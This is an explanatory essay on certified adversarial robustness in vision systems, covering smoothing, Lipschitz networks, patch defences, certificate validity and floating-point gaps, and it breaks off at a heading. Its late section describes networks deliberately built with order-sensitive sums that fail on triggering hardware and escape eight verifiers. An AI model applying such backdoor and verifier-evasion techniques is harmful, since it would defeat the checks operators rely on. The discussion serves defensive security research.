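# How long certified adversarial robustness lasts in deployed vision systems, and when to certify again

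## Adversarial images and how robustness is certified

Computer vision systems read road signs, screen medical scans and match product photographs. Nearly all of them rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights fitted to example images. The simplest vision system, an image classifier, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep its answer when someone alters the input to change that answer. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that no alteration of a stated kind will change a given model's answer on a given image.

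The proof remains valid for the system it originally described, but that system may since have received new weights, new chips or a new camera, and the streets in front of the camera may look different. How long a certificate applies to the system in use, and when the operator should renew it, depend on what the certificate covers. That in turn depends on how people attack vision models and how the proofs work.

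### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a person would still give the altered input its original label. Two research groups discovered the weakness independently, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name.

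The alteration can be too faint to notice on a screen. It is very unlikely to arise by accident, since random noise of the same strength leaves most predictions unchanged. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate it by using the gradient to find which way to change each pixel to increase the error. Repeating small changes of this kind is usually enough. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because an image altered to cause an error in one model often causes errors in others, an effect known as transfer.

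Adversarial images matter to cars mainly because of physical attacks, which change objects or light in the world, so the attacker doesn't have to edit the image file inside the car. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list dozens of these attacks, including printed patches, 3D-printed objects, projected light, and clothing whose pattern hides the wearer from a person detector. The best-known case is a set of stickers that cause classifiers to misread stop signs. Physical attacks also affect online shopping. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces photographs in which a tag-like patch on an item made the image search of Taobao and JD.com, two Chinese shopping platforms, rank the right product second or lower.

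A printed sticker of this kind is an adversarial patch. The attacker can set the pixels inside one region to any values but cannot change the rest of the image. This constraint is very different from one that allows only a faint change across the whole image, and the robustness proofs for the two have little in common.

### Why testing was not enough

An obvious way to test a model's robustness is to attack it. Adversarial training also uses the attacks to train the model. In each round, an attack algorithm searches within a fixed distance of each training image for the alteration that most increases the model's error. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered images. The search is approximate and may miss the worst alteration, so the procedure minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case error.

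What comes out is tested robustness: resistance to the attacks that somebody ran. The best such result that Brau and colleagues cite on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, is 74%, from a model whose training used 300 million generated images. Other attacks might still succeed on images within that 74%. (The figure also rests on a different measure of distance from the certified results further down, so the two do not compare directly.)

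Defensive distillation shows how badly testing can mislead. This early method trained networks differently to make them harder to attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. It did so by shrinking the gradients that attack algorithms follow by a factor of about 10³⁰. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual algorithms rarely found them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks that did not depend on those gradients in the same way, which eliminated the method's advantage.

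An attack is adaptive when its designer knows the defence and works around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that adaptive attacks broke many other heuristic defences. A failed attack is evidence that a defence resists that attack and perhaps similar ones. It is weak evidence that the defence would resist an opponent who has read the paper describing it, and that is the opponent who matters. A proof is appealing because it covers every alteration in a set, including those nobody has thought of.

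### What a certificate asserts

A classifier f is ε-robust at an image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x. These images x′ form the certified set, and the largest ε for which a method can prove robustness is the certified radius. Most work measures distance with the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' corresponding pixel values, with those values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

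Cohen and colleagues point out that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the same distance changes each value by about two thirds of a level.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent properties. A model may be very hard to fool without offering any way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier always permits an exact proof, though the certified radius may be too small to be useful. They also stress that a certificate proves an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model misclassifies a 50 sign as an 80 sign, a valid certificate means it will make the same error throughout the neighbourhood.

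### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a robustness certificate from any classifier without knowledge of its internals. It replaces the classifier with a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

A smoothed classifier, g, labels an image x by running a base classifier, f, on many noisy copies of x. Every pixel value in every copy gets fresh random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The label that f gives most often is g's answer. The certificate applies to g and gives no assurance about f on its own.

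Why should a vote yield a guarantee? An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old cloud and the new one overlap heavily, and since f gives the same answer to the same noisy picture whichever cloud it came from, the vote cannot swing far. Cohen and colleagues work out how far it can swing at worst. Suppose the winning label has a share p of the votes around x. Of all the base classifiers consistent with that share, the one that loses most votes under the shift divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. For this worst classifier the winner's share falls to

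Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The label is safe as long as this exceeds one half, which happens exactly when d is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. An attacker who moves the image by 1.0 could reduce the winning class's share to 63% at worst, and would have to move it by at least 1.16 to reduce that share to one half. If p is 0.80 instead, R shrinks to 0.42.

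With more than two labels, this short formula can understate the radius. The general formula is half of σ times the difference Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q), where q is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Because q never exceeds 1 − p, the short formula gives the same radius or a smaller one. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) explains this relation for a published implementation that uses the short formula. With σ = 0.5, if the winner has 80% and no other label has more than 5%, the general formula gives a radius of 0.62 and the short one gives 0.42.

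Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses typical settings, with 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to estimate its share. A binomial calculation then turns the count into a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% confidence. To get a lower bound of 0.99, the winner needs about 9,930 of the 10,000 votes. The radius of 1.16 also holds only with 99.9% confidence, because in up to one run in a thousand the bound on p is too high, which makes the radius too large.

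The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies establishes only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Using ten times as many copies raises the limit only to about 1.91, and processing them takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), a study of substitutes that need less computation, the 2019 procedure used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certifying its 50,000 validation images that way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

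A larger σ raises the radius for a given p, but it also adds more noise to the image, and a classifier trained only on clean photographs quickly loses accuracy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. A later approach removes the noise before classification with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They searched for the noise that makes these errors most harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 rose from 54% with an off-the-shelf classifier to 64% with theirs.

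Cohen and colleagues also proved that the L2 ball of radius R is the largest set that can be certified from f's vote shares alone. For any alteration longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares for which the answer flips.

### Proofs from inside the network

A bound-propagating verifier starts with a range for each pixel, say 0.40 to 0.42, and works through the network layer by layer, computing ranges that are certain to contain every value each layer's units could take. If the lower bound on the winning label's final score is above the upper bound on every other label's, no alteration within the pixel ranges can change the answer. This proof requires no sampling and has no residual probability of error. However, the ranges are overestimates that widen from layer to layer, so the verifier often returns "unknown" for an image that is in fact robust. Exact verifiers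 avoid this by finding either a proof or a counterexample, but the task is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU units, and Brau and colleagues conclude that this rules them out for real-time use on networks of interesting size. Patches are even harder for range-based methods, and Zhou and colleagues note that interval bounds can certify only low-resolution images against them.

Alternatively, the designer can build the bound into the network. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the network's scores can change per unit of change in the input. If L is known, dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2·L gives a certified L2 radius, which takes a single run of the network. Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but it is unknown and usually very large. Brau and colleagues show one CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network's gap of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance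 of about 0.07, while a network with a built-in bound certifies a radius of about 0.24. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for L2 changes.

### Certifying against a patch

A sticker can change a few pixels by any amount, so an L2 ball describes it poorly. Patch certificates therefore use a different certified set, which allows one square of up to a stated size, at any position and with any content. One family of defences cuts the image into pieces, has the classifier label each piece and counts the votes. If the true label leads by more than twice the number of pieces that a patch could touch, no such patch can change the result.

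*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against adversarial patches by covering parts of the image, and it works with any classifier. Its masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it sits. The defence first applies each mask in turn and records the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds each mask in the set as a second mask. If a minority label stays the same under all the second masks, the defence returns it. If none does, it returns the majority label.

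An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. No patch can then succeed, because some mask covers the patch. With that mask in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier returns the correct label, whatever second mask is added. The correct label therefore gets at least one vote in the first round, and if it is in the minority, it survives the second. A wrong minority label is always rejected in the second round because, whichever first mask produced it, one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. This holds even if the attacker knows the procedure and the model's weights.

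PatchCleanser's certification check is demanding. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GTSRB, a German benchmark of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The patch is a 20 by 20 pixel square in a 128 by 128 image, or 2.4% of the pixels. The masks form a 6 by 6 grid, and each is 38 pixels wide and hides about 9% of the image. The check makes one prediction for each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, and it certifies the image only if all 666 predictions are correct.

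With a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the defence certified 4.8% of 2,000 test images, although the network classified 99.2% of them correctly when nothing covered them. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit images, because these signs share a red ring and white disc and differ only in the digits in the middle. A mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In a smaller network that Saxena and colleagues examined mask by mask, the error was about 3% with a mask at the border and 50 to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. Of the 666 predictions, 138 involve at least one of those four masks, and a single wrong prediction is enough to lose the certificate.

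Their remedy, mask-aware training, changes the classifier's training images but not the defence. Each image is covered with a random pair of the defence's masks, and half the time one of the pair comes from the inner part of the grid. The network therefore has to learn to use whatever remains visible. Certified accuracy for the ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images with the defence running fell slightly, from 96.1% to 93.7%. Since neither the masks nor the check changed, the proof still applies without changes.

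The same study also attacked the defended classifier with actual patches, which lowered its accuracy to 85.7%. Accuracy on these images against the worst possible patch of that size is therefore between 60.0%, the certified lower bound, and 85.7%, the result under a real attack. It is probably below 85.7%, because Saxena and colleagues optimised their patches against the bare classifier without trying to beat the masking, and an adaptive attacker would presumably do better. The study used only digital patches and trained each network once.

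### Certified accuracy and current results

The 60.0% is a certified accuracy, the share of these test images that are both classified correctly and certified. Each certificate covers one image and is absolute within its terms, or nearly so with smoothing. The certificates for the 1,200 signs that passed therefore do not cover a new sign that a car meets on the road. The check used by Xiang and colleagues needs the true label, so it runs only on labelled test sets. They offer certified accuracy as an estimate of robustness in deployment and do not aim to guarantee individual images there. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks can compute a radius for an unlabelled image as it arrives, but the radius shows only that the answer is stable around that image, which may already contain a patch.

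The results below come from recent papers. The radii 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 equal 36, 72 and 108 brightness levels out of 255, and are the usual choices for Lipschitz networks.

| Method | Benchmark | Certified set | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2 radius 0.5 / 1.0 | 62.8% / 46.6% |
| Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2 radius 0.5 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 74% / 64% / 40% |
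| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | CIFAR-10 | L2 radius 0.14 / 0.28 / 0.42 | 81.7% / 68.6% / 55.8% |
| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | ImageNet | L2 radius 0.14 / 1.0 | 41.2% / 22.4% |
| PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | Patch of 0.4% / 2.4% of pixels | 94.3% / 89.1% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | Patch of 1% / 2% / 3% of pixels | 66.4% / 62.1% / 59.0% |
| PatchCleanser with mask-aware training (Saxena and colleagues) | GTSRB | Patch of 2.4% of pixels | 60.0% |

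The Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled the approach to two billion weights on ImageNet and used additional generated images for CIFAR-10. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing appears to be far ahead, 64% to 22.4%, up from the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019. But Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, and sampling error alone makes their 64% uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Their method also needs 10,000 runs of a large network for every certificate, while a Lipschitz network needs one and leaves no chance of error.

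Training a model for a larger certified radius also lowers its accuracy on clean images, meaning those no one has attacked. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for the two radii in the table. The small-radius model classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly and the large-radius model 41.0%, while a common type of undefended network classifies about 85% correctly.

The PatchCleanser baselines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appear in Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, who propose a faster defence with a single round of masks and report 75.5% for it on ImageNet, against PatchCleanser's 62.1%, for a patch of 2%. I would not lean on the higher number, and the reason is instructive.</thinking> 

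In that design, every possible patch lies under exactly k masks. When the labels disagree, the defence returns a label with exactly k votes or, if there is none, the majority label. A worst-case proof must assume that the attacker controls every vote from a mask that misses the patch. The attacker could leave one of those votes with the true label, giving it k + 1 votes. The exact-count rule would then no longer apply, and the defence would return the majority label, which the attacker has chosen. Unless the certification check excludes this case, the two-round figures are safer to use.

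## What has to stay true for a certificate to stay valid

Each certified accuracy in the table above applies to one model, one set of test images and one kind of alteration. An operator who relies on such a figure months later usually infers that the system is still robust because it passed certification. This inference depends on five premises.

1. The proof covers the computation that runs. A proof may assume exact arithmetic, for instance, while the chip in the camera rounds.
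2. The model has not changed since the proof.
3. The images the system now meets resemble the test images, and the right answers to them are still the same.
4. The attacks the system meets lie in the certified set.
5. Wherever the system has only tested robustness, it has met no attack stronger than the tests.

Premise 3 mentions right answers because they can change. If a road authority gives an old sign a new meaning, a model can keep giving the certified answer for that sign and be wrong every time. Premise 5 matters because certificates rarely cover a whole system. A car may have a proof for its sign classifier but only test results for the detector that finds the sign.

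The closest published list to the five premises is in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to work out what a robustness audit needs. It lists changes in the incoming data, the deployed model and the deployment conditions as reasons why old evidence stops representing the current system. The five premises separate these changes further because proofs and tests go out of date in different ways. Owotogbe and colleagues also expect any robustness claim to name the system, the behaviour it must keep, the conditions and the pass mark. The theorem behind a certificate already includes most of these.

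Even if all five premises hold, we can conclude only that the system is as robust as it was when it was certified. For example, the traffic-sign network that reached 60.0% certified accuracy after mask-aware training still has no certified correct answer for 40% of test signs.

### Truth, application and coverage

Asking whether a certificate is still valid can mean asking about the theorem, the system or today's images, and the answers can differ.

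The theorem concerns fixed weights, a fixed image and a fixed set of alterations. If the proof is correct, the theorem stays true permanently, even after the operator deletes the model. A smoothing certificate doesn't expire either, because the procedure behind it overstates the radius in at most one run in a thousand, and that rate doesn't change over time.

The theorem applies to the system in use only if premises 1 and 2 hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, warns that a deployment claim "can lapse without an obvious failure" and lists fine-tuning and firmware updates among the causes. A certificate for the old weights lapses as soon as new ones load. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that keeps a component's interface contract may need only a local re-check, while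 a changed boundary between components can invalidate several claims at once.

Coverage is the share of current inputs, including attacked ones, for which the certificate gives any assurance. It depends on premises 3 and 4, and it can fall even if the theorem is still true and the model hasn't changed.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) makes a similar separation between certifying a margin and using it, in an algorithm for controllers that must keep a safety margin. Once the data show that a margin keeps the risk below a level α, the algorithm never withdraws that certificate. Before every decision, it computes a bound d on how much the risk may have grown since then, and it uses the margin only while α + d stays within a tolerated limit. With α at 1% and a limit of 3%, the margin stays in use until d exceeds two percentage points. If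 no certified margin qualifies, the controller falls back on the largest one it has. The analogy with cameras is loose because there is no obvious way to calculate d for a street scene.

Two invented cases show how the meanings differ. In the first, a camera in a sealed cabinet checks bottle caps. The model's weights, the chip, the lamp and the lens stay exactly the same, the caps come from the same mould, and nobody tries a new attack. After five years, the theorem is still true, it still describes the model in the cabinet, and it covers as many caps as on the first day, so the passage of time alone has not invalidated the certificate.

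Some proposals treat age itself as the cause of decay. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), which concerns AI agents that trade rather than vision systems, multiplies a certified robustness score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification and λ is a decay rate. If the score halved every year, the bottle-cap camera would have 3% of its original score after five years, even though every certificate would still hold. The formula also doesn't fit the paper's reason for it, that decay starts slowly and then accelerates, because exponential decay is fastest at the start. The rule might still be useful for getting people to renew certificates, because conditions in real factories do change. Lamps dim and dust settles, and after five years without an inspection the operator no longer knows whether the premises hold.

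In the second case, the operator of a junction camera certifies its sign classifier on Monday for all changes within an L2 radius of 0.5. On Tuesday somebody puts a sticker on the speed-limit sign. If the sticker fills 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value there by half the brightness range, the L2 change is about 17, well outside the certified radius. The certificate has not lapsed, because the theorem still holds and still describes the model in the camera, but it no longer covers this sign. Had the operator certified against patches of at least that size, premise 4 would still hold.

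Coverage is also specific to one set of weights, and models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in it. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. They ran a leading verifier on 100 images per network. At one size of alteration, the networks were certifiably robust on 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. An operator who retrains with the same recipe and checks only the accuracy could lose most of the coverage without noticing.

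Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half to see whether a network that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 97% for the digits but as low as 31% for satellite pictures of frost on Mars, where a network's result on one half was a poor guide to its result on the other. These correlations are rough because they come from only ten networks and 50 images in each half, and the networks were tiny by present standards.

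### An image that may already carry a patch

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that certified accuracy on clean images is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the certified distance ε, for images from the same source. The proof assumes that images with different right answers lie at least 2ε apart and that an alteration of size ε never changes the right answer. Certified accuracy has to be estimated from a test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 2,000 test images estimate it to within about three percentage points with 95% confidence.

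That floor is an average over many images, so the system has to certify the live frame itself to tell the junction camera's operator whether to trust it.

A certificate computed on an attacked image can show that the attack did not change the system's answer. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) explains why for patch attacks. If the live image differs from its clean original by one patch, then the original is itself a one-patch change to the live image. A certificate that covers every such change therefore covers the original, even though nobody has seen it, and the system must give both images the same answer. Mangal and colleagues prove the equivalent result for distances. If the attacker moved the image by at most ε and the live image has a certified radius of at least ε, the attack has not changed the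 answer.

This works only for defences that certify the answer itself. Some patch defences certify detection instead. A patch can change the answer, but the defence guarantees an alarm if it does. To use that guarantee on a live frame, the system would also have to run its check on the clean original, which it doesn't have.

To find how many attacked images are guaranteed a live certificate, Yatsura and colleagues certify clean images against two patches, one for the attack that may have happened and one for the certificate to cover. Running attacks on test images can't give this guarantee, because a worse attack may exist. For attacks limited by distance, the equivalent is to certify clean images at twice the radius. This works with randomized smoothing because moving an image by d lowers its certified radius by at most d. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% of images at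 radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0. If an attacker is limited to 0.5, at least 74% of those images keep the right label, but only 64% are sure to keep it and also receive a live certificate of radius 0.5.

The doubling is harder to withstand when the attack uses patches. Yatsura and colleagues built a defence for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a scene. It makes several masked copies of the image, each showing different columns, fills in the hidden parts with a second model and takes a vote. One patch can spoil at most two copies, so if five copies all agree, one patch cannot change the result. Withstanding two patches takes nine copies, each showing about a ninth of the scene instead of a fifth. On ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes, they certified 46% of pixels against one patch covering 0.5% of the image, and 42% against two patches covering 0.1% each.

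### How MRCert certifies a patched image

Masking defences such as PatchCleanser are more accurate on clean images than defences that vote over pieces of the image, but until recently they could not issue live certificates for images whose patch had worked. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves why they could not.

PatchCleanser's check needs the true label, and on a live image the natural substitute is the model's prediction for the unmasked image. Suppose a sticker makes the model misread a 50 speed-limit sign as 80. The model still predicts 50 when a mask hides the sticker, so the two predictions differ and the check fails. This happens whenever a patch fools the model on an image that would pass the check without the patch. The defence can still recover the 50, but it can't certify it during a successful attack, when the operator would want a certificate.

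Adding masks while still comparing with the unmasked answer would not help, because the attacker controls that answer. MRCert drops the comparison when the image looks suspicious. If every pair of masks gives the unmasked answer, MRCert returns that answer, and certifies it if every set of three masks also gives it. Otherwise, it looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that answer. It issues a certificate if, under some first mask, the answer stays the same when any three more are added.

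Suppose the first mask hides the sticker on the 50 sign, and consider any image that differs from the live one by one more patch. In each of these images, the first mask and one other together hide everything that differs from the clean sign, and the answer is then 50 whichever two masks are added on top. MRCert accepts a label only if it holds for every choice of two additional masks. One of those choices is the pair that hides every difference, so a wrong label fails. MRCert therefore returns 50 for all these images, which include the clean original because pasting the missing piece of sign over the sticker restores it.

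The experiment used 500 ImageNet photographs with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of each image. The unprotected model misclassified 427 of them after the attack, including some it would have misclassified anyway. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the 427, or about 150 images. PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, recovered the right label for 67.6% of all 500 images, slightly more than MRCert's 62.4%, but certified none of the 427, as expected from the proof. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the unprotected model was wrong on every image, and MRCert certified the right label for 24.8%.

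The attack targeted the bare model without taking the defence into account, so an adaptive attacker might push these shares down. There is a floor, though. If a clean image keeps its correct label under any four masks, every version of it with a single patch of the stated size will receive a certificate for that label. This holds for 38.7% of ImageNet images with the smaller patch and 15.6% with the larger. (The 38.7% is a share of all images. The matching figure from the attack is 44.2% of the 500, comfortably above the floor.)

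MRCert certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE (57.8% against 63.5% for the smaller patch), though the two have almost the same accuracy on them. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That delay might be acceptable for a product photograph on a shopping site, but it would be too long for every frame in a car.

The guarantee applies only if an input is clean or carries one patch of at most the stated size. If a vandal puts a second sticker on a sign, the clean original is two patches away from the live image, so the certificate may not cover the original. MRCert still tries to recover a label for images that appear to have two patches, but it does not certify them.

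### Certificates for wrong answers

MRCert certifies that the model's answer on the live image matches its answer on the clean one, so if the model misreads the clean sign, the certified answer is wrong. An attacker can also cause a wrong answer to be certified. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues report altered images that receive a certificate for a wrong label, sometimes with a larger radius than the original image had.

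This does not contradict the theorems, as Vo and colleagues point out. Two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so if the original image has a radius of 0.8 for the right label and the altered image has a radius of 0.6 for a wrong one, the attacker must have moved the image by at least 1.4. A certificate of 0.6 on the live image rules out only attackers who stayed within 0.6. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of ordinary benchmark size, a change of 1.4 alters each value by about one brightness level, which can be invisible. A large radius on a live image is therefore no evidence that the answer is right, unless something else limits how far the attacker could have moved the image.

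A certificate measures how far an input lies from the nearest change of answer, but it does not distinguish a clean input from one that an attacker has already moved. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "detection without distinction" and makes it one of its main arguments. The paper adds that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can itself create a security risk because of what users expect from it.

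Mangal and colleagues argued the opposite two years earlier, so they do not answer these objections directly. They regard resistance to small, distance-bounded changes as a minimum for any model in a security-critical role, and they note that the methods for it extend to some other changes, such as rotations. Their strongest argument is that a better attack can overturn a test result at any time but cannot lower a certified lower bound, so premise 5 is not needed inside the certified set. They concede that when a system certifies inputs live, an attacker can make the check fail, causing the system to refuse inputs it would otherwise have answered correctly.

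The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over premise 4, whether real attackers stay inside the set chosen for certification. The junction camera shows how easily an attacker can leave a badly chosen set. For an operator, the choice of set therefore matters at least as much as the certified accuracy, and Cullen and colleagues are right that quoting a certificate without its set invites misplaced trust.

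There is little evidence from deployed systems to help settle the matter. Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted, and Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that significant challenges to meaningful deployment remained. Searches of the research literature found no study that tracks the certified robustness of a deployed vision system over months.

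## Whether the certified model is the one running

Premise 1 requires the proof to cover the arithmetic that the chip performs, and premise 2 requires the weights in the camera to be the ones in the proof. Most published certificates do not strictly meet premise 1 even on the day of issue, but for ordinary networks in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the gap seems too small to matter at the radii people certify. Breaches of premise 2 are far more common, because every update changes the weights. After an update, the share of certified images that can no longer be certified can range from almost none to most.

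### Rounding and the order of a sum

A neural network mostly computes long sums of products. Most proofs treat these sums as exact, but a processor keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only every second whole number. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore comes to 0 from left to right, but to 1 if the processor does the subtraction first. The 64-bit format gives 1 either way, but the same problem occurs at 2⁵³.

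Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. SoftSign, a function that some networks apply between layers, divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, the result never falls as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in float32. When x rises from 15 to about 15.000003, the result drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

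Engineers who deploy a network rarely choose the order in which it adds numbers. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units and then combines the partial results, and the split depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images in the batch. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations run by someone else, lists merged operations and task scheduling as further causes of variation. Software that forces identical results exists, but it runs more slowly and takes more engineering work. Verifiers run on the same kinds of chips, and Le and Cao point to the 2025 edition of an annual contest for network verifiers, in which the same verification gave different results on different hardware.

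On most images, these differences affect only the last digits of the scores and don't change the label. They can change it when the top two scores are nearly tied. Even the masking proof behind PatchCleanser relies on the classifier giving the same label every time to the same masked image. If a different batch size can change that label, this step of the proof fails for the image.

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish soundness about the exact network from soundness about the deployed one, and prove that the usual methods guarantee only the first. A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so its range always contains the exact result, but the range may not include every result the chip can produce. For example, adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ in 64-bit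 floating-point arithmetic gives 512, which is the exact answer, and a verifier using that order reports a range containing only 512. A chip that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones one at a time loses each of them to rounding, so it gets 0 after adding −2⁵³.

If the device always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier that uses the same order and precision is sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it, and they suspect the general problem is NP-hard.

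### Networks built to deceive a verifier

To show that the gap is exploitable, Szász and colleagues built five altered versions of a small network that reads handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. Each version contains a sum whose result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and that result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. Under the conditions that trigger the wrong answers, accuracy was 0.11%.

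The three order-sensitive versions were tested in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. One version, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. With the other library on an ordinary processor, it scored high on single images and low on batches. An operator who tested this version in batches of ten with PyTorch on a graphics processor, then ran it there on single frames, would have seen nearly perfect test results followed by failure on almost every frame.

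Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on the altered networks (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono). A verifier caught a network if it certified none of 100 test images. All eight caught the easiest order-sensitive network. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono also caught a harder one. The researchers attribute this to luck, since these tools may use wider ranges or happen to add numbers in a different order. All eight missed the hardest order-sensitive network and the precision-sensitive one.

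None of the eight environments actually triggered the hardest network, so for that one the experiment demonstrates a hole in the verifiers and no failure on a device. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order of summation that a complex system might use. I find that persuasive for weights of unknown origin.</br>

An ordinary certificate does not rule out a planted sum. This matters most when an operator downloads weights from a stranger, since an operator who trains a network in-house has little reason to expect one.

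### Ordinary networks, and a proof that includes rounding

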